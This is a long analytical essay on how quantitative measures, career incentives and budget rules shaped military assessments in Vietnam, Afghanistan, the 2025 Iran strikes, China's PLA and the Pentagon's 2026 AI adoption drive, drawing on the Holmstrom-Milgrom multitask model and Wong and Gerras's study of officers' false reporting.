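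On 15 August MACV's new intelligence chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, ordered that the figure for enemy combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend". He added that he was convinced this reflected the enemy's true condition, and he may have meant it, but an analyst who received the order could no longer report an increase. On 11 November Davidson and Westmoreland told reporters that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000 and that the war had passed the crossover point. By the end of January 1968 MACV's estimate was 225,000. Several years later MACV intelligence officers reviewed the evidence and put the January figure at 287,000, which was probably still too low.

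Johnson also called Westmoreland home to speak in public, the first time a president had summoned a theatre commander from the battlefield to do so. Westmoreland told journalists in Washington that the war had reached a point "when the end begins to come into view" and set out the phases still to come. One reporter, whose question DocsTeach reproduces, asked why none of them mentioned a North Vietnamese surrender. A declining estimate of enemy strength could not settle whether the war would end that way.

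The campaign seemed to achieve what Rostow's group wanted. The share of Americans who told the Gallup poll that the United States and its allies were making progress rose from 35 per cent in July to 50 per cent in December, though the two polls cannot separate the effect of the campaign from that of other news.

The split in the press supports Porter's idea of distance. Reporters in Saigon mostly doubted the figures. Some of them knew General Weyand, who commanded American forces around the capital and quietly gave them a more realistic picture. The most influential journalists worked in New York and Washington, far from these conversations, and found the statistics much more persuasive. In December the military editor of The New York Times wrote that fewer North Vietnamese troops were entering the South. At the time, large numbers were moving down the Ho Chi Minh Trail for the Tet Offensive.

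The offensive surprised the White House as well as the public. MACV had held down its classified estimates too, so the president's staff had fewer reliable figures. MACV had its own reasons to want good news, and Johnson was not solely to blame for its low estimates. But a weekly White House meeting on publicity is hard to explain without the political need to show progress.

### What Congress and the public saw of the war in Afghanistan

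The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years after the attacks of September 2001. By August 2021 it had spent $837 billion on the fighting and $145 billion on rebuilding the country, and 2,443 American troops had died. It first aimed to destroy al-Qaeda, then also to defeat the Taliban, and later to build a government that Afghans would trust and an army that could protect it.

Congress wanted to know what its spending in Afghanistan was achieving, so in the defence authorisation act for 2008 it required the Pentagon to report regularly on progress towards security and stability there. The act also created a watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). The Pentagon's reports needed measures that legislators could compare from one report to the next. Two of them, the readiness of Afghan units and the control of districts, show what could go wrong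 with such measures.

Coalition officers graded Afghan army and police units by how much outside help they needed. The top grade originally went to units that could operate independently, but the coalition then redefined it as "independent with advisors". The number of top-rated units could now rise without any Afghan battalion fighting better, and a legislator who looked only at the chart would have seen progress.

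The coalition also estimated how many districts the government and the Taliban each controlled or influenced, and SIGAR published the totals. The government's share fell from roughly seven in ten districts in late 2015 to a little over half in late 2018. The coalition then stopped making the assessment, telling SIGAR that it was of limited value to the commander's decisions. This reasoning had some merit, because control is hard to define and a count of districts gives a nearly empty one the same weight as a provincial capital. But the coalition dropped the measure when the results were unfavourable, and Congress lost one of the few trends it could follow.

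### What SIGAR found in 2021

In August 2021, as American forces left, much of the Afghan army stopped fighting and the Taliban took Kabul. Days later, SIGAR published *What We Need to Learn* (2021), its review of the whole American effort, as Task & Purpose's *Indecision, ignorance, and incompetence* noted. The review draws on thousands of documents and more than 760 interviews with officials, officers and aid workers.

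SIGAR separates three tasks that officials often treated as one. Monitoring covers outputs, such as the number of schools built. Evaluation covers outcomes, such as whether children were learning in the schools and whether the schools made Afghans more willing to support their government. Learning means changing the programme, or the strategy behind it, in response to the findings. Agencies put most of their effort into monitoring because it was easiest. A former senior military official told SIGAR that "we never broke the code on impact."

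Even the monitoring was often poor. Officials could rarely visit projects in dangerous areas, and sometimes paid the company running a programme to check its own work. A former official at USAID, the American aid agency, described a secret business in Kandahar that sold contractors photographs of building projects with false location data, so they could claim payment for work they had not done.

Spending was the easiest thing to monitor, and it often became the main measure of success. A USAID official recalled that Congress "was always asking, 'Did you spend the money?'" and seldom asked about effects. Senior leaders enlarged budgets over the objections of staff who warned that the money would be wasted. In Helmand Province, programmes that paid people for day labour did very well by this measure, but they spent so much that the local economy artificially tripled or quadrupled in size. Some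 teachers left their classrooms because day labour paid better.

SIGAR blames part of this on the need to show progress "in time to serve the ends of various political timetables". Report writers removed bad news, and programme staff who saw that the strategy itself was failing learned not to mention it. An adviser told SIGAR that USAID had asked for the word "mafia" to be removed from a description of high-level corruption. A senior official in Washington told SIGAR's staff of trying the number of troops trained, the level of violence and the control of territory as measures, and finding that none of them "painted an accurate picture".

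Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and officials had reason to blame Congress for the lost war. SIGAR also had a position to defend, because it had been urging agencies for years to take evaluation more seriously. But aid officials, soldiers and outside evaluators gave similar accounts, which are consistent with what happened to the Afghan army. The United States had counted the soldiers it trained, and SIGAR says that officials often assumed the effects of their programmes instead of testing for them.

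In Vietnam in 1967, a small group of officials promoted a particular claim about enemy strength. In Afghanistan no one needed to direct such a campaign, because the annual budget had the same effect. Agencies faced hard questions every year if they had not spent their money, but might never have to explain spending it uselessly.

### Why adding up local reports failed

Better data alone may not improve campaign assessments. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Connable (2012) argued that the problem was how headquarters combined the data. He found that the United States had used the same centralised, quantitative approach to assess its campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Staffs collected standard figures from every area, added them up and looked for national trends.

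This can fail even if every report is accurate. Suppose that two districts each suffer twenty attacks in April. By October, government troops have driven the Taliban out of one, while in the other the police have fled and the Taliban have nobody to attack. Both districts now report five attacks. A headquarters that adds them together sees the total drop from forty to ten and announces a 75 per cent improvement. The officers in each district know why attacks fell, but the national total leaves out their explanation, much as the single percentage from the Hamlet Evaluation System did in Vietnam.

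In his summary of the study, printed in Small Wars Journal (2012), Connable blames an "overreliance on aggregated quantitative" data. He lists Pentagon officials, the executive branch and Congress as the users of campaign assessments. This audience helps to explain why the method survived its failures. A battalion commander can work with a long account of one valley, but a senator voting on the war's budget wants to know how the whole war is going. Connable proposed an alternative he calls contextual assessment. He had finished the manuscript in mid-2011, and by the time it appeared the international command in Kabul had revamped its own process. SIGAR's later findings suggest that Washington kept demanding simple evidence of progress after the reform.

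### The dispute over Iran's nuclear sites

Leaders sometimes want a verdict before any reliable figure exists. On 22 June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours, before the intelligence agencies had issued a formal assessment, President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In a preliminary assessment that was later leaked, analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought that the most heavily fortified sites remained structurally intact and that Iran had moved its stock of enriched uranium.

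Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, written within days of the strikes, describes the administration's response. The director of the CIA cited "a body of credible intelligence" that the programme had been severely damaged, and the director of national intelligence said the sites would take years to rebuild. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, invited reporters to choose between "decimating", "obliterating" and "destroying". None of these statements included enough detail about sources or confidence for an outsider to check them. The leaked assessment was also weak evidence, because its analysts had marked it as low confidence and had not yet coordinated it with other agencies.

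Assessing damage takes time because analysts have to answer three questions: what physical damage the bombs did, whether the target can still function, and how its loss affects the enemy's wider system. Only the third comes close to the strategic question, and analysts usually answer it last. A satellite photograph taken the next morning may help with physical damage, at least above ground, but it cannot show whether machinery in a deep tunnel still works, or whether Iran has kept enough material and expertise to start again elsewhere.

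Quick counts of the damage in earlier wars had been far too high. During the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, the American command estimated from pilots' reports that it had eliminated nearly half of the armoured divisions in Iraq's elite Republican Guard. CIA analysts studying satellite images found far less damage, and many of the tanks turned out to be still working in the ground war. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks. A team that later searched on the ground confirmed hits on 93 and the complete destruction of only 26. The Serbs had used decoys and moved their equipment at night.

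The 2025 dispute complicates Porter's account, in which officials submit to an impersonal procedure because nobody will take their word. Trump's officials had such a procedure available, with standard confidence levels and review by other analysts, but they spoke before it was complete. A leader needs proof by a certain date. If a figure is ready by then, as strike totals were in the 2026 war with Iran, the leader can use it, and otherwise a strong adjective will do.

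### Distrust without elections in China

China's leaders may also want mechanical evidence because they have their own reasons to distrust the people who command their forces. Elections and budget votes should give them much less reason to want it, since they do not have to win a national election or defend a war before an independent legislature.

Since 2015 Chinese military media have repeated a criticism known as the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected (Blasko, 2019, *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities*). These five abilities are close to a definition of military judgement. By the end of 2018 the phrase had appeared in 163 articles in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

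Several foreign analysts link this distrust to China's interest in artificial intelligence. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict political events from news and social media, and others were for help with setting military objectives or choosing targets. Probasco and her colleagues conclude that the PLA sees such decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Many of the requests were small and probably experimental, and they do not show which systems the PLA went on to use.

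The "five incapables" are weaker evidence for this link than they first appear, because the PLA's direct response was to train its commanders harder. It cited the slogan to justify 17 large exercises in 2016, and *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes new courses for officers and more realistic training against specialist opposing forces. Kania treats the PLA's work on AI for command as a separate development, driven partly by a computer's defeat of leading players at the board game Go in 2016. She also warns against dismissing a decade of progress by Chinese commanders. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, offers another explanation, arguing that China uses AI-driven wargames and planning as a substitute for the combat experience its officers lack.

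The political scientist Jaehwan Lim puts more weight on distrust. By January 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, had removed five of the six members he had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) sees both the purges and the investment in AI as responses to the problem of controlling an army whose competence Xi doubts. But Lim's evidence shows that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not endorsed replacing commanders with machines. Among more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, he found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that gave the human commander the final say over AI. Since the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, these counts show the official position and not what Xi or his officers privately think.

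Lim also sees a danger in using software to get around unreliable subordinates. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness. A decision aid that draws on readiness reports will reproduce the exaggeration, and its output may look more objective than the reports. Software that finds ships in satellite images is much less exposed to this problem because it does not depend on what officers say about themselves.

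The PLA has already seen a version of this problem without AI. When its leaders began to reward units for finding their own faults, some units reported the same faults year after year to impress their superiors. By early 2015, military newspapers were calling this the "problem show" and warning against it.

### What legislators would have without figures

If leaders stopped asking for figures, legislators would usually have to rely on a general's word instead. Westmoreland had been telling reporters since June 1967 that the enemy was shrinking, on condition that they did not name him, and few of them believed it. Leaving out the estimate would not have made his assurances more truthful. With the estimate, later investigators could at least test the claim and say how wrong MACV had been, which they could not have done with a statement like "We are winning."

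Relying on officials' discretion without keeping records can also lead to failures. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the open, quantitative American style of regulation with the private, informal British one. British officials had not created a database of affected cattle and herds, which the reviewer counts among the failures behind the "mad cow" epidemic, and more trust in their judgement would not have supplied that information.

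SIGAR is the best evidence for this side of the argument. Reason's *The Afghanistan Lessons America Refused To Learn* recalls that SIGAR's staff exposed a natural-gas filling station that cost $43 million and should have cost $500,000. For more than a decade, its regular reports also showed that the reconstruction was going badly and that the Taliban were gaining ground. John Sopko, the inspector general, still wanted numbers, and told Congress that his office asked whether agencies had "meaningful, measurable metrics" for a project's success (Sopko, 2020). It also asked whether the project served American strategic objectives and whether the Afghans wanted it, questions that no metric could settle.

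Figures can expose a failing war, but exposure did not end the war in Afghanistan. Congress could read the reports of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) and kept funding the effort. A USAID official told SIGAR that a programme might get more money after a bad evaluation and less after a good one. Exposure also depended on who produced the figures. Congress had made SIGAR independent of the agencies it audited, so they could not stop it publishing its findings. But SIGAR relied on the military command for the district counts, and when the command stopped counting, SIGAR had none to publish.

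## How do careers and reporting systems reward what can be counted?

Officers in the field usually produce the figures that reach a president or a congressional committee, and many know that these figures will affect their careers. In Vietnam, an officer who reported too few enemy dead could be denied a promotion. Officers may exaggerate as a result. Rewarding a count can also do damage even when every report is true, because it draws officers' time away from work that nobody counts.

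### The multitask model

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when rewarding one kind of work harms another. Most earlier principal-agent models gave the agent a single task, and the principal only had to decide how strongly to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, some of which the principal could not measure. They had in mind a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

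In the two-task version, the agent puts effort t₁ into a task that the principal can measure and effort t₂ into one that the principal cannot measure. The work benefits the principal by B(t₁, t₂) and burdens the agent by C(t₁, t₂) in time and trouble. The principal sees only a signal x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays a wage w = αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward per unit of measured performance.

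Nothing in the wage depends on t₂, so the agent does only as much of the second task as they are willing to do anyway. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a higher α raises t₁ and lowers t₂. Leaving aside measurement error and the agent's dislike of risk, the reward that makes the two parties best off together is:

α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The principal should subtract the value of the lost work before setting the reward. If the lost work is worth more than the measured work gained, the best reward is negative. If the tasks help each other, as when an officer learns about a district by patrolling it, d is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more strongly.

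Holmstrom and Milgrom also examined a more extreme case, in which the agent can move attention freely between the tasks and the job is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. The best α is then zero, because any positive reward for the measured task would draw all the agent's attention to it. An agent on a flat salary has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the principal asks.

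In an invented example, an officer has 10 hours to divide between counted activity and understanding the enemy. The officer earns 3 evaluation points for each hour of counted activity and 1 for each hour of understanding. The value to the mission is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so neither is any use alone. An even split would give the mission a value of 25, but the officer earns the most points by spending all 10 hours on counted activity, which gives it a value of zero.

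| Hours of counted activity | Hours of understanding the enemy | Evaluation points | Value to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 28 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

An even split of hours between counted activity and other work is best for the mission, but each hour moved to counted activity adds two points to the officer's evaluation. Spending every hour on counted activity therefore earns the highest evaluation but contributes nothing to the mission. Halving the reward for counted activity from 3 points an hour to 1.5 would not change the officer's best choice, because other work earns only 1. The officer could split the hours evenly without lowering the evaluation only if both kinds of work earned the same.

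Real officers usually care about the war as well as their evaluations. If the officer in this example values each unit of mission value at half an evaluation point, he or she does best by spending seven hours on counted activity, and the mission loses only 4 of its 25 units. If each unit is worth a fifth of a point or less, the officer still spends all ten hours on counted activity. The harm done by the reward therefore depends heavily on professional commitment, which the evaluation does not record.

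Armed forces already pay fixed salaries by rank and length of service, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies they should, but promotion still rewards what is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom drew their supporting evidence from businesses, such as electronics manufacturers that preferred to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Evidence from the military is needed to show whether officers respond in the same way.

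### Short postings

In Afghanistan, as in Vietnam, short tours gave officers more reason to raise a count than to learn a district's politics. Sopko told Congress that most American military, embassy and civilian staff left Afghanistan after a year or less. Their replacements arrived knowing little or nothing about what had already failed, which he called the "annual lobotomy". In a speech, he quoted the remark "We have one year's experience twelve times over" from John Paul Vann, one of the first American advisers in Vietnam (SIGAR, 2018).

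Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) reports that American trainers got little preparation and rarely had a thorough handover, so each team taught the same small-arms tactics as the last. Each team could truthfully report that it had completed another course, but the Afghan units stayed at a basic level, and American troops did the harder missions for them.

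Armies have good reasons to bring people home after a year, but rapid turnover affects how progress is rated, in addition to the other problems it causes. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) found that American commanders' ratings of partner forces often followed the Americans' deployments. One colonel recalled that the ratings dropped to red when a new commander arrived and rose to green as that commander prepared to leave. For those ratings to be accurate, the partner forces would have had to improve during every tour and collapse at every handover. Some newcomers may have been stricter judges, but headquarters still could not tell from the ratings whether the partner forces were getting better.

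### What officers told Wong and Gerras

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, retired Army officers who worked at the Army War College, wanted to know what commanders reported when they couldn't complete all their required training and paperwork. In 2002 Wong had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later Army inspectors visited 16 locations, and at none of them could companies finish all their mandatory training and paperwork in the cycle that prepared them to deploy. Commanders could rarely admit to skipping any of it.

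Researchers spoke with scores of officers and some civilians. The officers included captains at two Army bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about twenty minutes they began to mention "fudging" and "checking the box".

One captain described a squad of nine soldiers who all had to take an online course, so they picked the smartest member to take it nine times. Another captain's company met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault training by gathering the platoons around their radios and telling them, "Don't touch girls."

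The evaluation system required superiors to hold a counselling session with each officer every quarter, and three people in the chain of command signed to confirm the dates. The sessions seldom took place, so officers made up the dates and made sure none fell on a weekend.

The Army was shrinking at the time, and few officers competing for promotion wanted to risk standing out by reporting honestly. One officer pointed out that a company commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent attendance at a course would be the only one in the Army to have failed, because everybody else would report 100.

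False reporting also spread to information about the enemy. In Afghanistan and Iraq, junior officers had to make an illustrated slide, known as a storyboard, after every contact with the enemy. One senior officer said that people stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work, and a captain admitted to saving old storyboards and copying from them. A headquarters that counted these reports could have concluded that the enemy was less active when officers were just reporting fewer contacts.

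This differs somewhat from what the multitask model predicts, because the captain with the storyboards was protecting time to plan the next operation. In the invented example, an officer who splits the hours evenly but reports ten hours of counted activity gets a perfect evaluation, and the mission still gets its full value of 25. The false report instead harms anyone who relies on it. Army staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the data, and one admitted submitting inaccurate data before joining the staff. Members of Congress who received answers based on that data may not have known to distrust it.

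Officers were more truthful when they understood what a report was for. One said that people sent prompt and accurate reports when they were under fire or needed to evacuate a casualty. They filled in reports carelessly when they could see no use for them.

Wong and Gerras are much better at showing how false reporting works than how common it is. They did not conduct a survey, and they give no figure for how many officers had lied and no comparison with other large organisations, so they cannot really support their statement that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties. Most of their examples concern paperwork, and they do not trace any failed strategy to a false report. But they also quote a 1970 War College study that found inaccurate reporting at every rank it sampled from first lieutenant to brigadier general. Almost everyone in the Army had been replaced by 2015,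 but the habit remained, which suggests that the cause lies in what the jobs require.

### Measuring aid to partner forces

In January 2017 the Pentagon adopted its first policy for judging whether its aid to foreign forces worked. Cappa (2017), in *Ray of Sunlight at the Pentagon*, welcomed the change. The Pentagon was spending $9 billion a year on this aid, and American civilian aid agencies already had to evaluate theirs.

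The Department of Defense's *Assessment, Monitoring, and Evaluation Policy for the Security Cooperation Enterprise* (2017) distinguishes outputs from outcomes. Before a major programme begins, staff must assess whether the partner government is willing and able to use the help, and write down why the planned activities should produce the desired change. Regional commands monitor the programme while it runs, and a central office in the Pentagon arranges independent evaluations, which usually need both qualitative and quantitative methods.

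This separation resembles one remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which an employer puts the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another so that rewarding the measured tasks does not draw effort from the others. But an adviser in the field still both trains the partner force and supplies much of the information about its progress.

An Air Force pilot and an Army analyst argue in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Schrödinger's Security Partner* that the policy has in practice favoured short-term results that are easy to count. Once a regional command chooses a measure, they write, advisers teach to it and partner troops rehearse for it. Many advisers told them that they did this to show how well they had taught. The reporting cycle ends before it is clear whether the partner force can plan for itself. The pilot and the analyst suggest that an adviser team might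 test whether 18 months of mentoring a supply battalion keeps more vehicles running, instead of counting the mechanics it has trained. An adviser on a one-year posting would leave before that test ended.

The two writers do not say how many advisers they interviewed, and some of their examples are weak evidence against the 2017 policy. Many of the misleading figures from Afghanistan predate it. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the United States spent more than $3 billion on security aid and trained elite units that became good at raids, but some officers who benefited later seized power. A better assessment might have revealed that danger without removing it. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that officials had not completed performance evaluations for the contractors who supported the assessment work.

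### How the Pentagon measures its adoption of AI

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.

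Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to devise measures of how fast each project deployed its software and completed an operational cycle, which would be a focus of the office's monthly reports to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research. The first demonstrations by users were due within six months, by 9 July. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, speaking at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, gave the office 30 days to define the speed measures. He said they would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department".

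The office also had to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet every month and could waive any requirement that was not in law. His list of "blockers" included contracting, hiring, certification and the testing that would show the Pentagon whether a model gives good answers. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

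The office had to create metrics for usage and "mission impact", and decisions about future funding would rest mainly on them. The Pentagon's programme evaluators would review the resources of exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. A general planning an exercise therefore has a reason to include AI even if it adds nothing.

Hegseth asked for evidence of results as well as speed. But a computer can count a tool's users every day, while the tool's effect on a campaign may take years to establish. A project manager who needs a better figure for next month's report will find it much easier to add users. The multitask model predicts that usage will therefore get most of the attention, even though both measures appear in the same order.

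On 5 June, President Trump issued a wider directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He told all national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but also to ensure they were reliable and controllable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticises the memorandum for requiring deployment within a month and for naming no office responsible for assurance.

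Neither criticism matches the text. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. Trump gave the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI to White House officials. The methods were to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. Kane and Chaudhry's objection that the memorandum directed no funding to assurance is better supported.

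They also report that the Pentagon missed the July deadline for demonstrations and, by 18 August, had made no statement about the projects' status. They cite no document for the missed deadline, and Hegseth had not required the demonstrations to be public. At least one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use. Still, the demonstrations were meant to show that the projects had produced something that worked, and the Pentagon had been much more willing to publish its user totals.

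### What the totals reveal about decisions

Most of the published totals date from May 2026. Stanley (2026) gave Congress several of them in *Written Statement for the Record*, as head of the Chief Digital and AI Office. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported another from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* covered use of the Maven Smart System during the 38-day air war against Iran, including the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) the system processed.

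| What officials counted | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI users across the Pentagon | About 1.5 million, up from 80,000 a year earlier | Smith |
| GenAI.mil users | More than 1.2 million | Stanley |
| People trained through GenAI.mil | More than 30,000 | Stanley |
| AI agents deployed through GenAI.mil | More than 60,000 | Stanley |
| Maven Smart System users | More than 50,000 | Stanley |
| Maven tokens on the busiest day | About 20 billion | Breaking Defense |

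Some of these figures are hard to interpret even as measures of activity. Stanley counted 60,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), and eight days later Smith wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Perhaps one total included agents that staff had built but not deployed. "User" is also vague and could mean someone who relies on the tool every day or someone who has logged in once.

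Maven's peak daily token use rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times its earlier level. That increase doesn't show whether the answers were useful. Officers may have been getting good answers and asking for more, but token use can also rise because answers are long and wrong, because officers have to ask repeatedly to get what they need, or because automated agents produce text that nobody reads. When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

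The training figure may be more informative. Only about one GenAI.mil user in forty had received training through the platform, although some may have had it elsewhere. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026), by four serving officers who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster, cites a study in which training made a large difference. People who had learned to use AI did better work and finished it 25 per cent sooner than people without AI. Untrained users did worse when they applied AI to tasks beyond its abilities, but a count of users would include both groups equally.

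Stanley also told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Officers could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Their choice affects the quality of their decisions, which Stanley's figures do not measure.

The Pentagon could measure decision quality more directly. Evaluators could sample the tool's old recommendations, see which ones officers accepted or rejected, and check whether each decision proved correct. They could also compare how staffs with and without the tool handle the same problem. Either method would take far longer than counting users, and the results would rarely be ready for a monthly report.

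### The case for counting users

Officials had good reason to care about adoption, because many earlier projects had never become useful. Stanley told Congress that older programmes had kept soldiers apart from the people developing their technology, so the systems they delivered were often obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. The team behind Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System grew, instead sent engineers to work alongside intelligence analysts who were watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. Despite their criticism, Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon was right to remove many of its barriers and should have done so sooner.

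Silver and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has invested billions of dollars in AI without integrating it widely. They blame habits and organisation as much as technology. A tool that nobody uses cannot improve decisions, so counting users at least lets officials identify the projects that have failed completely, early enough to do something about them.

Usage can be evidence of quality when people are free to ignore a tool. Maven's classified usage rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the Iran war, when staffs were under great pressure and would have had little patience with software that wasted their time. That is good evidence that Maven helped them, most likely by getting them through a large volume of work. It is weaker evidence that they chose better targets, since people may keep using a tool that is fast and convenient but sometimes wrong.

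Hurried testing could eventually reduce adoption too. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails. If use were voluntary, the Pentagon would see usage fall. But Hegseth has tied funding to usage and threatened the budgets of exercises that leave AI out, so people now have other reasons to log in. The usage totals will include planners who add an AI tool to an exercise to avoid a budget review as well as analysts who cannot work without one.

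## How do procurement cycles favour technical systems over human expertise?

The way the Pentagon buys things affects what commanders have to work with when they make decisions. A command that wants to understand a foreign government could license software that gathers news and intelligence about it, or employ more people who speak the language and know the country. The software is usually easier to fund because a company can demonstrate it, quote a price and promise a delivery date. But software projects also get stuck in the budget process, sometimes for years, so technology itself may not be what the process favours.

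### From a proposal to a budget line

The Pentagon still plans its spending with a version of the system that McNamara's comptroller introduced in the 1960s, now called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Its four stages overlap, so in any given month officials are spending one year's money, defending the next year's request in Congress and planning for the years after that.

Suppose a command makes two proposals early in 2027, each costing $20 million a year. One is for a software licence, and the other is for 100 linguists and regional specialists. The earliest regular budget that could still include either is the one for fiscal year 2029, which begins on 1 October 2028.

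In planning, officials compare what the armed forces can do with what the defence strategy requires. The software's supporters can point to a gap it would close, such as analysts having to search eight databases separately. Those who favour more specialists can say that the command often misreads the foreign government, but they will struggle to say how much 100 more people would reduce those errors.

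In programming, each service fits its plans into a five-year spending programme, which it submits in the summer of 2027. A programme of record already has a budget line there, so its managers argue mainly about the amount. Both of the command's proposals are new, so their funding would have to come from something else. The software company can supply a price and a schedule. The specialists need posts as well as money, and Congress sets the size of each service every year, so the service may have to give up 100 other posts. They also need time to train. The military's language school teaches Arabic, Chinese and Korean in courses of about 64 weeks, and a new graduate still has much to learn about a country's politics.

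Budgeting follows in the autumn, when the comptroller's staff review the figures, and the president normally sends the request to Congress in February. The request can list the software by name and explain what the money will buy. If the specialists are in uniform, their pay is included in an account of well over $100 billion that covers all military personnel, where a legislator is unlikely to notice or defend it.

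While offices are spending their budgets, officials check whether each one is committing its money on schedule, and they may take money from an office that has fallen behind. An office can commit $20 million in a day by signing a software licence, but hiring 100 people takes many months, and while posts are vacant the office appears not to need the money for them. Officials who ran aid programmes in Afghanistan were under the same pressure to spend.

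The budget cycle sometimes favours human experts over new software. Congress often finishes the budget late and passes a continuing resolution in the meantime, which holds spending near the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes. A new software project then has to wait, while specialists already on the payroll keep working.

### Money that expires in September

Congress divides the Pentagon's money into separate appropriations, each with its own purpose and time limit. Once that limit passes, officials can still pay for commitments already made, but they cannot make new ones.

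| Appropriation | What it mainly pays for | Time to commit the money |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | Pay and allowances for people in uniform | 1 year |
| Operation and maintenance | Civilian pay, training, fuel, repairs, many software subscriptions | 1 year |
| Research and development | Designing and testing new systems | 2 years |
| Procurement | Buying finished equipment | 3 years (5 for ships) |

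A new weapon can draw on the two longer-lived accounts, but linguists and regional specialists depend mostly on the one-year accounts. An office with $1 million left in September cannot safely use it to hire five permanent analysts, because their salaries would come out of future budgets that Congress has not passed. It can, however, sign a one-year software subscription on 30 September and use the software until the following September, or hire a company's analysts for a year on similar terms. The rules therefore favour whatever a company can sell under a short contract, and software is very easy to sell that way.

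The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney measured the September rush in federal contracts from 2004 to 2009 in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). The Pentagon accounted for most of the contracts by value. Agencies spent 8.7 per cent of the year's contract money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. Technology was among the categories that surged.

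Liebman and Mahoney checked whether the rushed purchases were worse by comparing official ratings of 686 major information technology projects worth about $130 billion. Projects from the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower overall rating, depending on the method of comparison. The Justice Department, which could carry over some unspent money for technology, had a much weaker surge. This suggests that the deadline causes much of the rush, though difficult projects might also end up in September because they take longer to negotiate.

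Liebman and Mahoney compared technology projects funded at the end of the fiscal year with earlier ones and found that expiring budgets push agencies into hasty contracts. Agencies cannot hire permanent experts with money they must spend by the end of the week. However, the study did not compare spending on technology with spending on staff, so it cannot show that expiring budgets take money away from linguists.

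### Two ways to understand Afghanistan

In January 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, published *Fixing Intel* with two colleagues. They complained that analysts knew much about insurgents but very little about the villages where the insurgents lived. They wanted analysts to travel between units, as reporters would, and collect what soldiers and aid workers had learned. In July Flynn also sent the Pentagon an urgent request for software to help analysts make sense of all their information.

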